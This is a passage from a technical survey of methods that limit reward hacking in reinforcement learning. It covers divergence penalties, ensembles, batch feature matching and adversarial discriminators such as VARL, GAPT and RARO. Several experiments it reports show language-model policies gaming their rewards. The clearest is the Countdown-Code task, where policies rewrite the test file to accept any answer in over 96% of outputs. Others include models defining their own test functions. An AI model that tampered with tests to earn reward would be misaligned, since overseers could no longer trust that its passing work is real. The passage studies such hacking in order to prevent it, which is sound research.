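$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac1r\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is the average over the policy's behaviour of $\mu/\mu_0 - 1$. Here $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are how often the policy and the starting policy visit a state and take an action there. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the proxy must improve by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any real improvement.

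The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio of the two frequencies, whereas KL grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. In the mistaken-rewards example, both exploits have a chi-squared divergence of about 1, so the more extreme one no longer gets a smaller penalty. Penalizing divergence in states instead of actions would not achieve this by itself, because Kwa and colleagues' result also applies to a KL penalty on states.

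The method estimates the divergence with a discriminator that keeps learning to tell the policy's behaviour from the starting policy's. The table shows median true rewards over five runs, with higher values better and the figures for traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic control | Glucose | Chat responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, untrained on the proxy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
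| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

In the glucose task, penalties on actions prevented the disaster but allowed no improvement, while the penalty on states and actions performed almost as well as training on the true reward. These results are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, and a developer usually can't measure the true reward.

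For a model that writes one reply, penalising states and penalising actions are equivalent, because the tokens already chosen determine the text so far. The story writer could therefore gain only by replacing KL with chi-squared. In the chat experiment that gain was small (16.94 against 16.81), and the KL runs varied by more than the difference. The distinction between states and actions matters more for agents that use tools or talk to people over many turns.

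Liu, Sun and Zheng (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026) train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. This gives a somewhat tighter bound. With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations, it guarantees a true gain of 0.28 instead of 0.25. Their policies had better worst-case rewards across five environments. Both methods depend on a correlation that the builder has to estimate, and neither guarantees anything about behaviour that the starting policy never shows.

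### Pessimism and ensembles

A penalty can also apply to individual outputs that are unusual inputs for the scorer. Yu and colleagues call their version caution. They train a small network on ordinary responses from the starting model to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's prediction error is larger for responses unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract the squared error from the reward.

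On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy with 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%. The small network was trained only on GSM8K responses, but the penalty also helped on other tasks. On the harder reasoning set, accuracy with 512 candidates rose from 1.7% to 11.0%. Using the penalty alone, which selects the most ordinary answer, gave 22.1%, so using the reward model lowered accuracy there.

The method needs only about as much extra compute as the reward model. Its bigger drawback is that it favours typical outputs, which suits mathematics better than fiction. Yu and colleagues tested it on choosing among finished answers, which is a weaker test than training. A policy under training might learn to write text that is both easy to predict and wrongly scored, because the small network is also fixed.

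An ensemble instead scores each output with several encoders. Averaging BLEURT with another metric prevented the collapse into hotel reviews, but an average still lets one very high score make up for a low one. Suppose three encoders each give an honest answer 0.7 and give an exploit 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2. The exploit has the higher average, at 0.73, but if the lowest score is used, the exploit gets 0.2 and the honest answer gets 0.7. The encoders' scores need to be on a common scale first, or the lowest score will usually come from whichever encoder typically scores lowest.

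Taking the minimum is stricter and will reject some good outputs that one encoder handles badly. Either way, compute grows with the number of encoders, and errors shared by all of them remain.

### A small, centred similarity bonus

Another way to limit a similarity reward is to give it a minor role beside a reward that is harder to exploit. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to put bugs into working programs and to repair them. Unit tests checked the repairs. The model earned a reward for writing a bug if its repairs succeeded between a quarter and three quarters of the time. With these rewards alone, it drifted towards difficult but unrealistic bugs, and its ability to repair bugs written by people rose and then declined.

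Choi and colleagues collected 900 reference bugs from people and language models. They used an encoder to embed the change that introduced each new bug and compared it with the five most similar reference changes. They subtracted a running average of recent similarity scores, clipped the result and added it to the reward with a weight of 0.20. A bug therefore earned a positive bonus only if it was more similar to the reference bugs than the model's recent average. They also mixed reference bugs into the repair training.

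| Training | Average repair rate |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play with reference bugs mixed in | 29.5% |
| Self-play with the similarity bonus | 30.9% |
| Both | 36.1% |

The bonus alone added 1.8 points, and most of the improvement required combining it with the reference bugs. The largest gains were on bugs from language models. On bugs written by people, the rate rose from 63.7% to 65.0%, a gain of fewer than two of the 127 test problems. In another comparison, ordinary self-play averaged only 20.9%, so small differences could easily be chance. An older encoder worked equally well, averaging 36.4%.

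The centring probably contributes less than it seems to. GRPO already subtracts the average reward of each group, so subtracting the same number from every valid bug changes nothing within a group of valid bugs, except through the clipping. But it keeps the bonus from changing the average advantage of valid bugs over invalid ones, which get no bonus. The small weight also offers limited protection because, as with the small likelihood bonus, GRPO's rescaling lets similarity determine the whole update when all the bugs in a group earn the same main reward. A more robust safeguard is that the encoder never scores the repairs. If the model exploits the encoder, the bugs become less useful for practice, but a broken repair still fails its tests.

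### Matching the statistics of a batch

The limits so far leave a basic problem in place, which is that scoring each output separately favours an average of the references. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, compare the average embedding of the policy's outputs with the average embedding of the reference data. The policy writes $n$ outputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for a prompt with reference $y^*$, and a frozen encoder $\phi$ embeds them. Output $j$ earns

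$$r_j = 2\,\phi(y_j)\cdot\phi(y^*) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\phi(y_j)\cdot\phi(y_k).$$

The first term rewards similarity to the reference, as before, and the second penalises similarity to the policy's other outputs. Maximising this reward reduces the squared distance between the policy's average embedding and the average embedding of everything people might have written. One reference per prompt is enough to estimate the direction of improvement, because the variation among possible references adds only a constant to the loss.

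Suppose the comic and grim stories from the earlier example have embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so that people's average is $(0.5,0.5)$. Average cosine similarity is highest for a story halfway between them, at $(0.71,0.71)$. But a policy that always writes this story has a squared distance of 0.09 from people's average, while one that writes the comic and grim stories equally often has a distance of zero. This works because all embeddings have length 1. The average of different embeddings is always shorter than that, so no single output can match it.

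Matching the average does not ensure that each output resembles a reference. If the embeddings had a third dimension, stories at $(0.5,0.5,0.71)$ and $(0.5,0.5,-0.71)$ would also average to $(0.5,0.5,0)$, although neither is the comic story or the grim one. Jelassi and colleagues show that only the true distribution achieves a perfect match if the features are rich enough, and they hypothesise that their large embeddings come close. The encoder still misses some differences between texts. If it gives a correct sentence and its negation the same embedding, both terms of the reward are the same for the two. The second term also does not reward variety that the encoder misses.

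The model trained in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from programming questions and answers, with sampled outputs of only eight tokens. The encoder was a frozen copy of the starting model, which supplied internal activations from three depths. On coding benchmarks, the trained model solved 54.8% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 48.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 53.5% after reinforcement learning with unit tests. With 16 attempts, the figures were 77.1%, 72.8% and 75.2%. The trained model also predicted held-out reference solutions best, with a loss of 0.207 per token, compared with 0.338 for the starting model, 0.289 after fine-tuning and 0.774 after reinforcement learning.

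These results show that the reward can teach useful behaviour, but they are a weak test of exploitation because eight tokens leave little room for padding or loops. The quality of the encoder mattered less than expected. A 7-billion-parameter encoder gave similar results, and one with random weights did only modestly worse. Removing whitening, which stops a few strong directions in the embedding from dominating, hurt results more. The method is slower than fine-tuning because the policy has to generate several outputs for every update. Jelassi and colleagues also describe a version with a smaller weight on the second term, which makes outputs closer to the reference but less varied and brings back some of the pull towards an average.

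### From symptom to remedy

The same symptom can have several causes, so trying the first remedy also tests the diagnosis. If the remedy does not help, the builder should look for another cause before making the remedy stronger.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs grow until they reach the length limit | Per-token averaging, or a frozen discriminator that favours length | Exclude unfinished outputs from the update and retest the reward on padded answers |
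| Outputs shrink or episodes end early | Summed negative rewards, or similarity measured by precision alone | Average over tokens, use F1, or give the end of an episode its own reward |
| Phrases repeat within an output | Likelihood reward with no upper limit | Stop paying for likelihood above an ordinary level |
| The same output answers many prompts | A text that the scorer rates highly against any reference | Add a metric of a different kind |
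| Answers to one prompt become alike | A score that treats each output separately | Match batch statistics |
| Outputs closely copy training examples | Repeated training on prompts with one reference each | Make fewer passes through the data |
| The second evaluator falls below its expected score | Errors on outputs unlike the scorer's training data | Return to the last good checkpoint and penalise unfamiliar outputs |
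| Both evaluators approve, but readers find wrong facts | A blind spot that the evaluators share | Check numbers, names and negation separately |
| A few outputs have enormous rewards | Heavy-tailed errors in an unbounded score | Clip the score |
| A fresh classifier relies on formatting | A surface feature that raises the reward | Remove formatting before scoring |

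## Adding a co-trained discriminator to a task reward

A co-trained discriminator can also act as a check on a task reward, such as passing unit tests. The task reward measures whether an output works, and the discriminator measures whether it looks like the reference data. A policy that exploits the tests usually writes things no demonstrator would write, which lowers its discriminator score. The tests, in turn, penalize a policy that copies the style of the demonstrations without solving the task.

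### Multiplying correctness by resemblance

Damani and colleagues call their version of this design Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL). For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = c(x,y)\cdot D(\phi(y),x),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails, and $D$ is the discriminator's output, as before. The function $\phi$, called the feature map, determines which parts or properties of the output the discriminator receives. The expected reward is the policy's pass rate multiplied by the average $D$ of the outputs that pass.

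The multiplier on the task reward has to be positive. The log-ratio doesn't meet this requirement, because its average against an optimal discriminator is minus a KL divergence, which is never above zero. With a divergence of 0.4, a policy that passes half the time averages a reward of −0.2, and one that passes 90% of the time averages −0.36. A policy that fails every check gets zero, the highest possible expected reward.

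An upper limit also matters, as the values of four possible multipliers show:

| Multiplier | $D=0.01$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | −4.6 | 0 | 6.9 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | 0.10 | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| $D$ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.999 |

With the square root, one output that the discriminator classifies as a demonstration with high confidence gets as much reward as 32 outputs for which it is uncertain, so a single misclassification could dominate an update. Damani and colleagues use $D$ itself, which is the only one of the four options that is both positive and bounded.

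### Choosing what the discriminator compares

For bug fixing, the feature map removes the policy's reasoning and leaves the corrected program. For stories, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite describes each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in at most three sentences per aspect, and the discriminator compares these descriptions.

Damani and colleagues also tried giving the discriminator the full text of the stories. The discriminator relied heavily on length, so the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training, and the policy earned less reward for quality. The descriptions mostly hide length, so the discriminator has to compare broader properties.

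The descriptions miss some flaws, such as a sentence that the policy repeats in every story. They also contain opinions, because the instructions ask Gemini to point out plot holes and assess originality. The resemblance reward may therefore partly reflect Gemini's view of quality.

*ADP* (2026) replaces the usual comparison of movement style in walking robots with a comparison of dynamics features. The aim is to keep the robot's dynamics close to the reference data even after something disturbs the robot.

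### Bug fixes and stories

The bug-fixing data paired 22,000 faulty programs from programming contests with the fixes people had written. Training with VARL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on new problems from 50% to 65%, about the same as training with unit tests as the only reward. But the model trained only on the tests rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions not to, while the sizes of VARL's edits closely matched those of human edits.

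One program had two errors. It stored the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing, and it used the wrong symbol for powers. The model fine-tuned on human fixes corrected only the second error. The policy trained on the tests wrote a new program, which was also wrong. VARL corrected both errors and left the rest unchanged.

A policy trained with the discriminator alone also made small edits, but its accuracy did not improve. The discriminator had apparently learned what human edits look like, but not whether an edit works. Edit size is also easy to match, because the discriminator receives the faulty program along with the fix. The experiment does not show that VARL's fixes resemble human ones in subtler ways, such as readability.

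For stories, the task reward was a judge model's preference for the policy's story over a human one. Damani and colleagues trained with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge and evaluated with GPT-5.5. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's preference alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% of them were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

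VARL's stories were closer to human ones on a set of 15 features, including tone, pacing and genre. This comparison somewhat favours VARL, because some of those features (tone, descriptive richness and originality) also appear in the descriptions its discriminator received. VARL's win rate was 22%, so GPT-5.5 still preferred the human story almost four times out of five.

### A test that the policy can rewrite

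The third experiment used a task from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) designed to measure reward hacking. The policy receives one file containing a puzzle, such as combining 2, 29 and 54 to make 56, and another containing the program that tests the answer. It returns both files and earns the reward if the returned test accepts the returned answer. The policy can therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, here with (54/2) + 29, or by rewriting the test to accept anything. Running the original test on the returned answer shows which it did.

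Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on demonstrations by OpenAI's o4-mini, a tenth of which hacked the test. They then trained it on the hackable reward with KL weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. All three policies hacked in more than 96% of outputs. With VARL the rate was 1%, and the share of puzzles truly solved rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when the original test was the reward. Hacking increased briefly around step 30 of the VARL run, then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to identify them as the policy's work.

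As with the stories, they attribute the KL penalty's failure to its token-by-token comparison, because hacked and honest outputs share many tokens. The penalty was also small. Suppose the fine-tuned model hacks once in 100 outputs. A policy that always hacks, in the same ways, then has a KL divergence from that model of $\log 100 = 4.6$ nats. At the largest weight, the penalty is 0.046, while the reward for passing the test is 1.

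A heavier KL penalty can stop hacking but may also prevent the model from learning the task. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by defining its own test function. Increasing the KL weight suppressed this hack, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. Other penalties may suppress hacking while allowing more learning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards flatter regions of the reward, where its theory predicts the reward model is more accurate. This outperformed a KL penalty in several experiments with language models.

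### Adding instead of multiplying

The builder could add the discriminator's score to the task reward instead of multiplying the two. For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues found little difference. For the hackable puzzles, multiplying worked much better, and an example shows why. Suppose the discriminator gives hacked outputs 0.05 and honest ones 0.6, and the policy solves 20% of puzzles when it tries:

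| Reward | Honest attempt, on average | Hacked test |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.80 | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 |
| Product | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

Hacking earns more than an honest attempt when the task reward and discriminator score are added, even though the discriminator recognises the hacking. Multiplying them reverses this, but only because the policy can already solve some puzzles. If it solved only 5% of them, an honest attempt would earn 0.03 on average under the product, which is less than hacking would earn.

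Damani and colleagues train with GRPO but leave out its usual rescaling, and this omission probably helped. When every honest attempt in a group fails, a hack that earns 0.05 still has the highest reward. Rescaling would reinforce this hack as strongly as one that earned 1. Without rescaling, a small reward produces a small update.

Adding the discriminator's score to the task reward remains common in robotics, where task rewards are often graded rather than pass-or-fail. *PhysHSI* (2025) trains humanoid robots on a weighted sum of a task reward, a term that discourages excessive force and speed, and a discriminator's score for natural movement. *Manipulate as Human* (2025) uses a similar sum and sets the balance between the terms by hand before training, a step that multiplying them would make unnecessary.

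### Faults in the demonstrations

VARL's hacking rate is 1%, which is lower than both the 10% in its demonstrations and the rate the theory predicts. If 90% of the policy's passing outputs are hacks, an optimal discriminator scores hacks at $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.10$ and honest solutions at $0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 0.90$, so training discourages hacking. But if only 1% are hacks, it scores hacks at 0.91 and honest solutions at 0.48. Because hacking is now rarer than in the demonstrations, an optimal discriminator rewards it until the rate returns to 10%.

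The actual discriminator was evidently not optimal in this sense, probably in part because half of its examples of the policy's work were sampled from everything the policy had written, including the hacks from around step 30. The policy may also have hacked too rarely for training to reinforce the behavior. Longer training could have brought some hacking back, and the policy would almost certainly have kept a fault that appeared in most of the demonstrations.

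Khalifa and colleagues found that, without a discriminator in training, a few bad demonstrations can lead a model to hack most of the time. Only two of the eight models they tested learned to hack when trained directly with reinforcement learning. For the other models, the researchers first added fine-tuning on demonstrations, about 1.2% of which contained hacks. After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model hacked more than 96% of the time. Removing the hacked demonstrations from the fine-tuning data kept its hacking near zero and led to the highest true reward of any remedy they tried, about 0.78.

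A builder who can detect a hack therefore has simpler options than a discriminator, such as filtering the demonstrations or penalising any change to the test file. VARL is more useful when nobody knows in advance what the hack will look like. But the experiment is weak evidence that it would work then, because a rewritten test is plainly visible in the files the discriminator receives. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not cover exploits that a model disguises or spreads over many steps.

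### An accompanist that repeated its chords

In live music, a policy can exploit its reward without breaking any rule. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to accompany a musician's melody with chords in real time. The policy chooses a chord for each sixteenth note before it receives the melody note for that moment. Part of its reward was the cosine similarity between embeddings of the melody and the chords. Another part came from a classifier trained to tell real pairs of melody and chords from random ones.

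The policy learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost any melody, even though training averaged scores from several reward models, penalized playing the same chord more than four times in a row, and included an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. The KL weight was only 0.001, so this is again evidence about a weak KL penalty.

Their remedy, Generative Adversarial Post-Training (GAPT), adds a third reward, $-\log(1-D)$, from a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those in songs. All the rewards have equal weight. The discriminator's training has two phases:

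1. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator gets one update for every five of the policy's.
2. For the remaining 800, the discriminator gets an update only when its reward to the policy has averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates.

A reward of 1.0 corresponds to $D = 0.63$, so in the second phase the discriminator is updated only when the policy is fooling it. It was updated 27 times, about once every 30 policy updates. The schedule keeps the discriminator from becoming too good at detecting the policy's outputs and keeps the reward stable between discriminator updates. Damani and colleagues use a similar rule, updating their discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs is below 80%.

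Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of time that the melody note belonged to the chord. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct patterns in a set of chord sequences. ReaLchords is an earlier accompaniment model trained by reinforcement learning without a discriminator.

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unseen collection | Diversity, unseen collection |
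|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. The gain in diversity also appeared across three training runs and with a version of GRPO, where the diversity score on test songs rose from 16.9 to 26.6. The small gain in harmony on test songs is less certain, since it is about the size of the variation between GAPT's runs. The diversity measure is not fully independent of the reward, because both use the same chord encoder.

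Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. They played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised together with the system. The musicians gave GAPT the highest average rating on all three questions. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for how quickly it adapted and for the musicians' sense of control, but not for how well its chords matched the melody. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

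The study does not isolate the effect of the discriminator, because ReaLchords was trained on only one of GAPT's three song collections and had no entropy bonus, and the musicians did not try GAPT without its discriminator. The session recordings are still consistent with the simulated results. The two systems had similar harmony (0.467 and 0.462), and GAPT had higher diversity (11.8 against 9.8).

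When Wu and colleagues removed the rule-based penalties, the policy hacked the remaining rewards, which included the discriminator's score, by writing sequences that were not valid chords. Real songs contain no such sequences, so a good discriminator should have rejected them. Either it failed to, or its score was too small a part of the total reward. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences mostly fixed the problem.

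When the discriminator received the melody along with the chords, diversity on test songs fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. The researchers suspect that the discriminator memorised particular pairs of melodies and chords from the training songs. It did not need the melody input because the coherence rewards already penalised chords that did not fit the melody.

### Replacing the verifier with a critic

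Cai and colleagues use an adversarial critic as the only source of information about quality. In their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), a single language model acts as both policy and critic, and the critic reasons before giving a verdict. On mathematics problems, the critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. When it can't tell the answers apart, it does better to declare a tie, because guessing would earn 0.5 on average. The policy earns 0.6 for a tie and 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's.

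| Task and model size | Best alternative without a verifier | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Wins against expert poems, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO improved accuracy with no task reward, whereas VARL's discriminator alone did not improve bug fixing. The reasoning of RARO's critic probably accounts for part of the difference, since without it the critic labelled every comparison a tie and the policy stopped learning. The reference answers may also have made mistakes easier to detect. In the mathematics data they are short final answers, so the critic can often detect a mistake because the two answers differ. A faulty program is harder to recognise by comparing it with a correct one.

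RARO scored about nine points below a verifier on mathematics, so a reliable verifier is still the better choice when one is available. RARO also takes 15% to 32% longer per training step and needs more steps on the arithmetic puzzles.

Stability depended on a store of all the policy's past answers, which supplied half of the critic's training examples. Without the store, the policy cycled through patterns that temporarily fooled the critic. The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic output only ties. Accuracy with the smallest model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. On poetry, the rewards oscillated even with the store, although the poems improved overall. Damani and colleagues likewise report that their engineering reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

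### When the policy should depart from the examples

A discriminator cannot distinguish an exploit from a legitimate method that is better than anything people have tried, because an optimal discriminator gives a score of zero to any method that no demonstrator used. VARL multiplies the task reward by the discriminator's score, so a correct solution that uses such a method earns no more than a wrong answer.

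The product can also favour a less reliable method. Suppose small edits fix 60% of bugs and have $D = 0.5$, while rewriting the program fixes 90% and has $D = 0.2$. The expected rewards are 0.30 and 0.18, so training favours the small edits, even though a programmer who mainly wants working code would prefer the rewrite. Damani and colleagues describe correctness as the primary objective, but the product guarantees only that a wrong output never gets a higher reward than a correct one.

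So far, adding a discriminator has reduced measured task performance only slightly, if at all. VARL matched the accuracy of training on unit tests alone, and its win rate on stories was only slightly lower than that of training on the judge's preference alone. But too much weight on resemblance does cause harm. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on GAPT's discriminator, harmony on test songs fell from 0.497 to 0.456, and diversity did not improve.

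A builder could guarantee part of the reward for every output that passes, for example by multiplying by $(1+D)/2$ instead of $D$. An unfamiliar but correct solution would then earn at least 0.5, but so would one that hacked the test. Choosing the feature map is a more selective way to leave room for invention. In the puzzle experiment, the discriminator received only the finished files, so it could not penalise the policy for reasoning differently from the demonstrator. The policy learned to search through many more combinations before answering.
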